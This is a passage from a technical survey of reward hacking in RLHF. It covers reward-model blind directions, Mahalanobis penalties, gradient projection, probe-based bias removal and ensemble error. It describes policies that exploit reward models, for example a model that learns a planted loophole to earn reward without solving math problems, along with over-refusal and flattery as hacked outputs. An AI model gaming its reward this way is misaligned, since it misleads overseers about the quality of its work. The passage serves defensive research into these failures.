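A traversal for a reward model might change a dose from 4 grams to 14 grams while adding just enough flattery to keep the score level. That would show that flattery can compensate for a wrong dose, but the model might still penalize the wrong dose. To test for blindness, a researcher would have to remove the flattery and see whether the score drops.

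### From images to text

Text changes in discrete steps, such as from "4 grams" to "14 grams", whereas pixels can be changed by small amounts and still give an image. The least noticeable direction in a reward model's hidden state may therefore not correspond to any sentence. People also can't judge whether a hidden state has become worse by looking at it, so the experiment that made eigen-distortions convincing has no direct counterpart for reward models.

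There is some evidence that local analysis of a text model predicts its response to real edits. *Geometry matters* (2020) sampled 1,000 Yelp reviews and found that those with a larger top eigenvalue of the Fisher information tended to be more fragile to word substitutions. But that result concerns oversensitivity, and the bottom of the spectrum could be less informative.

Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Fisher-IRG*, deal with discreteness by building their matrices around real sentences. They took 1,800 sentences, each with 10 paraphrases and 64 versions that change the meaning, and ran them through seven language models. For each group of sentences they averaged the Fisher information of the next-token prediction with respect to the hidden state, then solved

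$$F_{\text{changed}}\,v=\lambda\,(F_{\text{paraphrase}}+\varepsilon I)\,v.$$

The top 16 solutions span a subspace that contains much of the information about meaning that the models use. Replacing the component of a sentence's hidden state in this subspace with the one from a paraphrase changed the prediction by only 0.003 nats on average, compared with 3.79 nats when the replacement came from a sentence with a different meaning.

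Both matrices here describe the model's own sensitivity, so the method finds directions that the model uses. Finding directions that a reward model neglects would require replacing the numerator with the average of $dd^\top$, where $d$ is the change in the hidden state caused by an edit that evaluators say matters. With the reward model's sensitivity in the denominator, the top solutions would be directions in which important edits move the state a lot but change the score very little.

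Tanvir and Zhong also computed subspaces from the covariance of hidden-state movements and compared them with those from the Fisher information. The average cosine between matched directions was 0.056 to 0.071 in the language models. Two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would average about 0.05, so the two methods found almost unrelated directions. Sampling error doesn't explain the difference, because repeating either method on fresh edits gave a much more similar subspace. A researcher who uses a covariance matrix to find insensitive directions may therefore miss them.

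A search for published work that applies eigen-distortions to language reward models found none, although a single search could have missed some.

Local analysis can also mislead when an edit is large. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) uses the Fisher matrix to approximate the KL divergence caused by a small movement of the hidden state, with an error that grows as the cube of the movement. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) notes that the approximation can be too high or too low for larger movements. Suppose a model gives one of two answers a probability of 99%, and an edit lowers that answer's logit by 6. The approximation predicts a divergence of 0.18 nats, but the probability falls to 20% and the actual divergence is 1.55 nats. When a model is very confident, local analysis can therefore classify a direction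 as blind even though a large edit along it would reverse the prediction.

Some blind directions persist over long distances. Many networks are piecewise linear, and Balasubramanian and colleagues note that when a path crosses $n$ linear pieces in a $d$-dimensional input space, there are typically $d-n$ independent directions in which movement has no effect on a given output in any of those pieces. A path through 100 pieces in 4,096 dimensions would have 3,996 such directions. Most of them presumably correspond to nothing a person would care about.

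### Penalizing unfamiliar features

As the calculation from preference pairs showed, the reward model's weights are uncertain along directions where the feature covariance has small eigenvalues. A developer can penalize the policy for moving in those directions.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use such a penalty and justify it by pessimism, the principle of assuming the worst reward that the data allow. Let $\hat\eta$ be the fitted reward head, and suppose the true head $\eta$ satisfies

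$$(\eta-\hat\eta)^\top\Sigma\,(\eta-\hat\eta)\le R^2.$$

This region is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions in which the training features vary a lot and long in directions in which they hardly vary. Let $\delta=\phi-\mu$ be the difference between a response's features and the average features of the reference policy's responses. To find the lowest score that any head in the ellipsoid would give to $\delta$, write $\eta=\hat\eta+\Sigma^{-1/2}u$ with $\|u\|\le R$. The score is then $\hat\eta^\top\delta+u^\top\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta$, which is smallest when $u$ has length $R$ and points directly against $\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta$:

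$$\min_\eta\,\eta^\top\delta=\hat\eta^\top\delta-R\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

The square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in standard deviations instead of raw units. A shift of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation along a direction with eigenvalue 1, but ten standard deviations along a direction with eigenvalue 0.0001. The policy trains on the learned score minus $\gamma$ times this distance, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

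Miao and colleagues call the penalty equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning, but that claim is too strong. In their proof, each response has its own worst-case head, whereas one true head must apply to all responses. If half of a policy's responses lie at $+\delta$ and half at $-\delta$, no single head can lower both scores, but the penalty does. The penalized objective is therefore a lower bound on the pessimistic objective and more cautious than necessary. The proof also assumes a linear reward, while their reward model computes its score with a small neural network.

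The penalty is also less cautious because it assumes that the two responses in a preference pair are independent. $\Sigma$ is estimated from single responses, so under this assumption the differences between paired responses have covariance $2\Sigma$. But both responses answer the same prompt. If the topic largely determines a feature, so that the pair has a correlation of 0.9, the differences have only 0.2 times the variance of single responses. The penalty then understates the uncertainty in that direction by a factor of about three.

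The features come from an information bottleneck. The reward model first compresses each response into a short list of numbers, typically 64 to 256 of them, with some random noise. Its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a term that grows as the distribution of these numbers departs from a standard normal. Keeping information about a response increases this term, so the model should keep only what helps it predict preferences. Miao and colleagues call the reward model InfoRM and the Mahalanobis penalty IBL (information bottleneck latent regularization).

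The same distance also serves as an alarm. If the reference policy's features are normally distributed in 64 dimensions, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with a mean of 64, and only 1% of the reference policy's responses exceed about 93. The alarm measures the share of the trained policy's responses above that threshold. The 1% false alarm rate is only approximate, because Miao and colleagues first discard outlying reference responses to make the rest fit a normal distribution better.

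The tests covered four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labeled a response as hacked if it was very repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or went off topic. The hacked responses consistently lay far from the reference responses, and the share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Stopping a run when the alarm went off gave better policies than a KL penalty did. Neither Euclidean nor cosine distance separated the hacked responses. In the hidden states of a standard reward model, outliers were not a reliable sign of hacking, so the alarm depends on the bottleneck.

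The table compares policies trained on InfoRM with the Mahalanobis penalty against policies trained on the same reward model with no penalty or a KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the comparisons. Each cell gives the percentages that the policies with the Mahalanobis penalty won and lost, and the rest were ties.

| Policy | No penalty, helpfulness prompts | No penalty, harmlessness prompts | KL penalty, helpfulness prompts | KL penalty, harmlessness prompts |
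|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28–24 | 39–16 | 57–13 | 30–24 |
| Mistral 7B | 32–19 | 42–20 | 51–16 | 33–27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32–28 | 35–20 | 51–17 | 32–28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26–21 | 44–18 | 62–17 | 32–26 |

The penalty helped most on harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still showed some hacking. It added little on helpfulness prompts, but the KL penalty did much worse there, by an amount that depends on its weight. This fits the argument that a KL penalty also discourages harmless changes in wording.

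These results concern conspicuous failures. A fluent answer with the wrong dose fits none of GPT-4's three criteria for hacking, and GPT-4 could easily miss the error when judging quality too. The bottleneck may even make such an error harder to detect. If labelers ignored the dose, information about it doesn't help the reward model predict preferences, and the bottleneck penalizes keeping it, so training should remove it. Right and wrong doses then produce the same compressed features and the same Mahalanobis distance. The distance penalty is therefore suited to undetermined directions, in which the features remain visible to the model but varied little in training. It doesn't help when the model has discarded the feature, or when the feature varied widely in training and labelers ignored it.

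### Watching the direction of training

The sensitivity and covariance matrices describe the reward model. A third approach looks at the policy's own weights. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, take the total change in a weight matrix since the start of training, $\Delta W_t=W_t-W_0$, and split it by singular value decomposition:

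$$\Delta W_t=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each term moves the layer's output along $u_i$ when the input contains the pattern $v_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The first term is the strongest single change that training made.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math problems whose prompts contained a loophole that let the model earn reward without solving the problem. They compared the leading output direction $u_1$ at steps 20 and 80. The cosine between the two directions averaged about 0.8 in a clean run and was roughly 0.2 lower in a run where the model learned the loophole, falling below 0.1 in some layers.

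This suggested a way to block the loophole. Deng and colleagues first train the model briefly on clean supervised examples and record the top $K$ output directions of that update, $U$. During reinforcement learning they replace each gradient $G$ with

$$U\Lambda U^\top G,$$

where the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ weights each direction by its share of the clean update's singular values. The policy can then change a layer's output only in directions that the clean examples also used. The table gives the true reward, measured on prompts without the loophole.

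| Training | Peak | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Projection, $K=1$ | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, $K=5$ | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, $K=10$ | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The projected runs reached at least as high a peak as the unmodified one, so the method did more than slow learning down. But it may only delay the policy from exploiting the loophole. With $K=5$ or $K=10$ the policy avoided the loophole for about 200 steps, and with $K=1$ for at least 400. If the stated batch size counts sampled answers, two epochs take about 190 steps, so the table ends just before the policy may start exploiting the loophole with $K=5$ or $K=10$.

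Deng and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. It covers one small model and a loophole planted in the prompts, and it doesn't test a learned reward model. A change in the update's direction doesn't identify which feature is drifting, and it could equally mean that the policy has begun to learn a useful skill missing from the clean examples. Gradual drift by association might not change the direction, since the update can keep pointing toward more polish throughout the run while the answers become less accurate.

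## Finding directions with probes, and removing them from the reward

A spectral search returns unlabeled directions. If a developer already suspects a particular feature, such as hedging, they can find its direction with only a few hundred example answers and some averaging. They can then check whether the reward head uses that direction, and remove it from the score if it shouldn't count.

### Difference-of-means probes

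Fein and colleagues built such a probe for hedging. They wrote each answer twice, once plainly and once after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They ran both versions through the reward model and recorded the hidden state at the last token, just before the reward head. If $\mu_+$ is the average hidden state of the hedged answers and $\mu_-$ that of the plain ones, the probe is the difference between them, rescaled to length 1:

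$$p=\frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{\|\mu_+-\mu_-\|}.$$

Both versions contain the same question and answer, so these mostly cancel in the subtraction, and $p$ mainly reflects the hedge. The dot product $p^\top\phi$ estimates how hedged a new response is.

Comparing $p$ with the reward head $\eta$ shows how the feature affects the reward. In the earlier example with fluency and dose, the probe for a correct dose is $(0,1)$. Its cosine with the head $(1,0)$ is 0, so the dose has no effect on that head's reward. Its cosine with $(1,5)$, which rewards a correct dose, is 0.98, and its cosine with $(1,-5)$, which penalizes one, is −0.98.

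| Can a linear probe read the feature? | Cosine with the head | What the reward model does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Near zero | Ignores the feature on average |
| Yes | The sign an evaluator would want | Uses it |
| Yes | The opposite sign | Misuses it |
| No | Not meaningful | Has no linear trace of it for the head to use |

With a linear head, $\eta^\top(\mu_+-\mu_-)$ is exactly the average score gap between the two groups of answers, so a developer who only wants to know whether the model rewards hedging can score both groups and skip the probe. The probe is useful for distinguishing a feature that the network represents but the head doesn't use from one that the network no longer represents. Giving the head some weight along $p$ may fix the first problem but not the second. Hedging was easy to read in all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. A linear classifier's AUC, the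 chance that it ranks a random hedged answer as more hedged than a random plain one, ranged from 0.81 to 1.00.

### Subtracting a direction from the score

Null-space projection removes the probe's direction from the hidden state:

$$\phi'=\phi-\alpha\,(p^\top\phi)\,p.$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ removes the hidden state's entire component along $p$. To remove several probe directions at once, Fein and colleagues first make them perpendicular to one another. Since $\eta^\top\phi'=(\eta-\alpha(p^\top\eta)\,p)^\top\phi$, editing a linear head once has the same effect on the reward as editing every hidden state, and neither requires retraining.

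They tried this on three recent reward models from Skywork, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older model, DeBERTa. The loss when a correct answer hedges averages 22.6 points but varies widely between these models. To test for length bias, they compared a correct solution to a grade-school math problem with an incorrect one, then expanded the correct solution from about 170 words to about 480 and compared again. A model without a length bias would be equally accurate both times.

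| Reward model | Points lost when the correct answer hedges, before and after projection | Change in accuracy when the correct answer is wordy, before and after projection |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4, then −3.6 | +34.2, then +0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6, then −1.5 | −11.8, then −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1, then 1.8 | −13.9, then −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6, then 0.5 | −25.0, then −6.4 |
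| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1, then 0.8 | −7.5, then −5.5 |

The projection nearly eliminated the hedging penalty and reduced most of the length effects. DeBERTa had scored wordy correct solutions higher 84% of the time, but only because they were long. With the length direction removed, it did no better than chance. The projection also reduced some models' preference for answers in a particular position in a list, but did not change Skywork-Llama-8B's preference among multiple-choice positions.

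Projection sets the average score gap between hedged and plain probe examples to zero, but gaps on individual examples can remain. Before the projection, Skywork-Llama-8B almost always scored the plain version of a correct answer higher than the hedged version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Afterward, it scored the plain version higher 65% of the time when it had ranked that answer correctly, but only 34% of the time when it had not. The model's scores could therefore reflect whether a hedge was appropriate, but a general penalty on hedging had outweighed this effect.

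The method worked poorly on agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues built a probe from answers that accept or reject a user's suggestion and projected it out. On MMLU, the AllenAI model's agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 50% to 36%, but its agreement with correct ones, on questions it would otherwise have missed, fell from 83% to 37%. On grade-school math, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%. A linear classifier barely separated agreement with a right user from agreement with a wrong one (AUC 0.49 to 0.77), so removing one largely removes the other.

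They also class sensitivity to particular models' writing styles as resistant, but the evidence is weaker. Each reward model's scores had an absolute correlation of 0.2 to 0.4 with how typical a response was of at least one language model. However, removing a single direction lowered the AUC for style to between 0.53 and 0.62, close to the result for hedging.

Removing the length direction improved best-of-64 selection on math problems only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8% on average. The whole gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the four newer models hardly changed.

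### Editing the head against known flaws

*HARVE* uses the same algebra to target flaws in answers. For each reward model, it takes the three or four kinds of legal flaw on which the model did worst in REWARDHACKBENCH, the benchmark of matched sound and flawed answers. Within each kind, it keeps only the training pairs in which the flawed answer scored higher. It averages the shift in hidden state from sound to flawed answer over those pairs and rescales the result to length 1. The directions for different flaws overlap, so a singular value decomposition turns them into a set of perpendicular directions $U$. The new head is

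$$\eta'=\eta-\alpha\,UU^\top\eta.$$

For the targeted flaws, the edit raised the sound answer's win rate on held-out pairs by a reported average of 21.1 percentage points, although the individual models' results average about 24. The reported gain was 13.7 points larger than the gain from the better of two fine-tuning runs on the same flawed answers mixed with ordinary preference data.

The strength $\alpha$ ranged from 1.10 to 2.50 across the eight models. Setting $\alpha=1$ would remove the head's weight along the targeted directions. Any larger value reverses the sign of that weight, so the edited models penalize what they used to reward. At $\alpha=1.25$, for example, the reversed weight is a quarter of its original size.

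Projection probably repaired a blind direction, even though it would seem useless against a true one, since a head with no weight along a direction has nothing to subtract. Before the edit, three of the models had seemed almost blind to omitted elements of a legal test, preferring the complete answer only 57% to 69% of the time. After it, their results for flawed reasoning as a whole imply a rate of at least 84% for omissions.

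The choice of training pairs may explain this. Suppose the head is $(1,0)$ and the flaw moves the hidden state by $(0,1)$, so the head is blind to it. Other differences between the two answers randomly change the state's first entry. In pairs where the flawed answer won, those differences must have favored it, so the average shift might be $(0.25,1)$. Projecting out that shift with $\alpha=1$ changes the head to about $(0.94,-0.24)$, which penalizes the flaw.

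The measured cosines fit this account. The cosine between the head and the average shift toward the flawed answer averaged −0.05 over all training pairs but +0.24 over the pairs that fooled the model. *HARVE* interprets the increase as a sign that fooled pairs better isolate what the model rewards. Some increase was inevitable, because the shift has a positive component along the head in every pair where the flawed answer wins.

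Other abilities changed too. In GRM-Llama-3.2, accuracy on the hard version of RM-Bench rose from 32% to 64% for chat but fell from 36% to 29% for mathematics. Accuracy on the untargeted flaws fell slightly in three of the eight models. *HARVE* doesn't train a policy on any edited reward model, so its results cover only fixed pairs.

### Features that nobody named in advance

A sparse autoencoder can split a score into parts without a list of features. It rewrites the hidden state as a sum of learned directions $d_i$, each multiplied by an activation $f_i$ that is zero for most responses. With a linear head, the score splits in the same way:

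$$r\approx c+\sum_i \omega_i f_i,\qquad \omega_i=\eta^\top d_i.$$

If a feature has weight 0.5 and activation 3, it contributes 1.5 points. To find out what a feature means, researchers look at the texts that activate it most.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied this to a reward inferred from behavior. They collected responses from a policy before and after RLHF and trained a network to pick out the post-RLHF response. The network's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with those of the reward models used in training. They then looked for features that raised the score unusually much on examples of reward hacking. For policies that had learned to write at length, they found 22 such features: eight for verbose elaboration, six for restatement, five for unnecessary caveats and three for list-like padding. For policies that refused too much, they found 19, covering refusal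 templates, hedging and safety phrases. Further training that penalized the flagged features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2% without reducing appropriate refusals.

The method doesn't require naming the features, but it needs roughly 100 to 500 labeled examples of the hacking, so someone must already have noticed the failure. Its selection rule also can't find a blind direction, because a feature that the head ignores contributes nothing to the score. Beigi and colleagues add a term to the autoencoder's loss that makes the autoencoder more accurate along the head, but also more likely to miss features the head ignores.

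A developer could use the same decomposition to look for blindness. They would train the autoencoder without that term, then list the features that vary a lot between responses but have weights near zero. Most of these features would be harmless, and a pharmacist or lawyer would have to pick out the ones that matter. The search would miss anything the network doesn't represent.

Other work with autoencoders also focuses on oversensitivity. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) flips a reward model's choices with paraphrases, stock phrases or a trigger word planted during training. A classifier could detect the flips from autoencoder features but hardly at all from the raw hidden states. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies process reward models for mathematics and uses statistical tests to find features that differ between ordinary steps and steps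 labeled as hacks. It scores each solution as if such a feature were present and as if it were absent, then averages the two scores. The adjusted score no longer depends on the feature, just as if the feature had been deleted.

### Making a reward model blind on purpose

A full projection creates a blind direction on purpose, unless the feature is irrelevant on every prompt and nothing relevant shares its direction.

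Both conditions are easy to violate. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* includes a warning that the response may be harmful or misleading among the phrases it treats as leaving an answer's substance unchanged. If a misplaced warning of this kind doesn't affect a model's score, a justified one may not either. Likewise, a developer who removes "unnecessary caveats" from a reward may lose the caveat about drinking in the answer on paracetamol.

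Fein and colleagues measured such a loss when they removed the direction for expressed confidence. They added a low, medium or high confidence label to each answer and checked whether the reward model scored higher confidence labels above lower ones when it had identified the right answer. Full projection raised the correlation between the two from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Apparently, the Qwen model scored confident answers higher in general, which obscured a useful signal, while the Llama model's response to confidence was itself the useful signal. At $\alpha=1.5$ the correlation was close to zero in both.

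The direction removed for one feature can also contain features that the reward should keep. Suppose the hidden state has one entry for length and one for safety warnings, and the reward head's weights are $(0.5,1)$. Long answers exceed short ones by $(1,0.5)$ on average, because they also contain more warnings. Projecting this difference out of the head leaves $(-0.3,0.6)$. Long and short answers now have equal scores on average, but the head penalizes length and gives warnings 40% less weight.

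A general benchmark may not reveal the damage. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the projections and 69.3% with the length, position and hedging directions all removed. Fein and colleagues count any drop smaller than 5 points as acceptable. If 2% of a benchmark's prompts concern doses, a reward model could become blind to dose accuracy and lose at most 2 points.

### A length penalty that made answers overconfident

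Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what happens to a policy when a developer corrects one feature. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps of GRPO against a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, and subtracted a charge for length:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. They used penalties $\lambda$ of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each.

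| Measure | No penalty | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, an open-ended trivia test | 56% | 41% |

Answers became shorter, as intended. Neither multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU nor the policy's tendency to give in to a user who disagreed changed significantly. But the policy became more confident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the change.

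Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. Suppressing one feature redirects optimization onto others that correlate with it. They point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already penalize. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to posts asking whether the poster was at fault in a dispute. After adjusting for model and prompt, responses that sided with a poster whom other readers had blamed were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a length penalty could also encourage flattery.

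The covariance identity gives a simple account of the mechanism. Under the exact optimum, increasing $\lambda$ changes the average of any feature $f$ at the rate

$$-\frac{1}{100\,\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,n).$$

Features correlated with short answers increase, while those correlated with long answers decrease. The reward model affects this formula only through the policy used to measure the covariance. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the penalty had side effects, but weaker evidence that the reward model's bias toward confidence caused them. Training a policy on the length penalty alone would help settle this. Shorter answers could also lower accuracy directly, by leaving less room to reason before answering.

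Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published correction that estimates how reward depends on length and subtracts the estimate. With all prompts pooled, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n selection compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the correction often replaced one bias with another. After the correction, all four newer reward models favored shorter answers to general instructions and longer answers to math problems, and the accuracy of one model's selected math answers fell by 3.6 points. The probe method did better, although one of the five models it edited also selected worse answers to general instructions than before the edit.

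### Why a fixed audit set cannot certify a repair

An audit set is a fixed collection of prompts and responses on which a developer compares a reward model before and after a correction. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the set includes the true reward of every response.

Their proof holds the audit set, the reward model, the correction and the true reward fixed, and changes only the reference policy. The audit scores stay the same because none of them depends on the reference policy, but the optimized policy and the effect of the correction both depend on it.

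In a simplified version, length, confidence and accuracy are normally distributed features, each with variance 1 under the reference policy. The true reward is accuracy. The learned reward gives length a weight of 1, and the correction sets that weight to zero. For a linear reward with weights $w$, the optimal policy shifts the average features by $Cw/\beta$, where $C$ is the reference policy's covariance matrix. At $\beta=1$, the correction therefore changes each feature's average by minus its covariance with length.

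| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

The same correction to the same reward model can thus succeed with one policy and do harm with another.

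The theorem relies on the audit set not coming from the reference policy. Samples from that policy would reveal the covariances, which in this example are enough to predict all four outcomes. But real policies are not normally distributed, and strong optimization produces responses that a modest sample from the reference policy won't contain.

### Measuring several features under optimized policies

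Lamparth and colleagues propose optimizing one policy against the reward model before the correction and another after it, then comparing the two. Best-of-n selection or a short run of PPO or GRPO is enough. They recommend measuring the change in true reward and in several features besides the target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They prove that these measurements are enough to tell the four outcomes apart. This follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes, but it makes clear what a developer has to report. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reports all of these measurements. Twelve showed that true reward improved under an optimized policy but didn't measure a full set of other features.

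They also recommend testing on at least two reference policies from different model families, and reporting how much the correction changes the scale of the scores. Changing the scale shifts the KL-penalized optimum without affecting ranking accuracy. When Fein and colleagues removed the hedging direction from one Skywork model, the average gap between good and bad answers on RewardBench 2 shrank from 20.2 to 5.2 points, while accuracy hardly changed. If all score differences shrank in proportion, the optimum would shift as if the KL penalty were almost four times as strong. A developer who compared policies at the same $\beta$ could then mistake the effects of weaker optimization for an improvement in the reward.

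Measuring true reward remains the hard part. The length experiment used accuracy on trivia questions as a proxy for it, and a multiple-choice test alone would have missed the harm. Even a full comparison can rule out substitution only among the features it includes. For example, if a length penalty led a medical assistant to leave out drug interactions, measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and trivia accuracy could easily miss the omission.

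## What reward-model ensembles detect and what they leave open

An ensemble can reveal some flaws in a reward even when the developer has no list of features to check. The developer trains several reward models for the same task and scores each response with all of them. Where the scores differ, at least one model must be wrong, so disagreement can flag possible errors. The developer can also train the policy on the average or the lowest of the scores, hoping that a mistake made by only one model won't matter. Both methods work less well the more errors the models share.

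### Shared and individual error

Suppose $J$ reward models score responses on the same scale, and write member $j$'s score as

$$r_j=q+c+u_j,$$

where $q$ is true quality, $c$ is the *common-mode error* that all members make together, and $u_j$ is member $j$'s own error. Let these errors be independent of one another and average zero over the responses to a prompt. Let $D$ be the disagreement on a response, the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows that

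$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean})=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

Averaging reduces only the individual errors. Disagreement measures only the individual errors, because $c$ cancels when the mean is subtracted from each score.

If the errors of five ensemble members each have variance 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the shared part of the error has variance 0.6 and each individual part has variance 0.4. The error of the average then has variance $0.6+0.4/5=0.68$, and the expected disagreement is $0.8\times0.4=0.32$. With a hundred members, the average would still have an error variance of about 0.60.

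| Correlation between five members' errors | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

Among ensembles whose members are equally accurate, the one whose members agree most has the least reliable average. Five members with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, since $1/0.68\approx1.5$. In an audit of real reward models, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* estimated that four members were also equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

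### Why scores alone can't identify a shared error

An ensemble's scores alone, like a single model's, can't distinguish a blind direction from a correct invariance. If all five members give 2.0 to both "Up to 4 grams" and "Up to 14 grams", they may be right to score them equally, or they may all overrate the second answer by the same amount.

In general, an ensemble's scores can't separate quality $q$ from the error $c$ that its members share. For any function $h$ of the response that averages zero over the candidates, replacing $q$ with $q+h$ and $c$ with $c-h$ leaves every score unchanged. Everything calculated from the scores also stays the same, including disagreement and the correlations between members. This holds for any number of members, so adding more doesn't help. Measuring the shared error requires either an outside measure of quality or an assumption about where the errors came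 from.

An outside measure of the ensemble's errors has errors of its own. Suppose a researcher subtracts a stronger judge's score from every member's score, and the judge's error has variance 0.5 and is independent of the members' errors. The error variance of the ensemble's average then appears to be 1.18 instead of 0.68. Because the same judge error enters every member's difference, the researcher can't distinguish it from an error the members share.

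Two quality measures with independent errors solve this problem. The researcher calculates the ensemble's error against each measure and takes the covariance of the two errors. The measures' noise drops out, leaving an estimate of 0.68. In a simulation where the correct value was 0.625, the method's estimates stayed within 0.002 of it at every noise level.

The two measures' errors must be independent of each other and of the ensemble's errors. An error common to both measures stays in the estimate. An error that either measure shares with the ensemble is worse, because subtraction removes it and makes the ensemble look more accurate than it is. For example, if labelers ignored the dose, another reward model trained on their choices can't reveal that the ensemble is blind to it.

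An exact answer check and a separate judge are more likely to be independent than two similar language models, but most open-ended prompts have no exact check. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* compared two held-out judges from different model families. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one judge was a poor measure there.

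Even with an exact check, the method needs a lot of data. On the math problems, a guarantee based on 80 pairs of responses was useless because its allowance for sampling error, about 0.61, was far larger than the typical estimate of 0.017. Useful precision would take roughly 100,000 pairs.

### How much error a search can exploit

A policy that searches for high scores will tend to find responses that the ensemble overrates. Suppose best-of-$K$ selection keeps the response with the highest average score out of $K$ candidates. Let $z_k$ be the average's error on candidate $k$, with variance $v$ and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. For any $\lambda>0$,

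$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k z_k\Big]\le\frac1\lambda\log\sum_{k=1}^K\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda z_k}\big]\le\frac{\log K}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{2\log K/v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. Apart from any constant error on the prompt, the ensemble therefore overestimates the selected response's quality by at most this amount on average. The selected response's true quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice this amount on average.

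| Reward | Bound on overstatement, $K=100$ | Bound on overstatement, $K=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 3.03 | 4.29 |
| Five members, correlation 0.6 | 2.50 | 3.54 |
| A hundred members, correlation 0.6 | 2.36 | 3.34 |
| Five members, correlation 0 | 1.36 | 1.92 |

Increasing the ensemble from one member to five lowers the bound at $K=100$ from 3.03 to 2.50, but searching over about 870 candidates raises it back to 3.03. If the five members' errors were uncorrelated, returning to 3.03 would take 10 billion candidates. These are upper limits, and actual losses may be much smaller. The bound doesn't apply if the errors have heavier tails.

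In one test, five real judges chose among 32 answers to each math problem from a small language model that solved only 3% of problems on a single try. Averaging the five judges' scores raised the share of correct choices by a modest 2.8 percentage points over a typical single judge. Neither taking the minimum score nor penalizing disagreement did clearly better than averaging.

### Disagreement along undetermined and blind directions

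Whether ensemble members disagree about a feature depends on why the reward model got it wrong. As before, suppose the hidden states are fixed and each member learns only its reward head.

| Training data | Weights that the members learn | Disagreement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pair varies the feature, and heads start at random | Different and arbitrary | High | Arbitrary weight shrinks toward zero |
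| No pair varies the feature, and weight decay has its full effect | Zero | None | Blind |
| Pairs barely vary the feature, and all members use the same pairs | The same poor estimate | Low | Keeps the error |
| Pairs barely vary the feature, and each member uses a random resample | Different poor estimates | High | Keeps most of the error |
| Many pairs vary the feature, but labelers ignored it | Nearly zero | Nearly none | Blind |

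Disagreement among ensemble members is a good sign that the data leave a direction undetermined only if something makes the members' weights on it differ. Random starting weights make them differ when the data contain no information about the feature. As the ensemble grows, these arbitrary weights cancel out and the average reward becomes blind to the feature. The feature can still drift through its association with other features.

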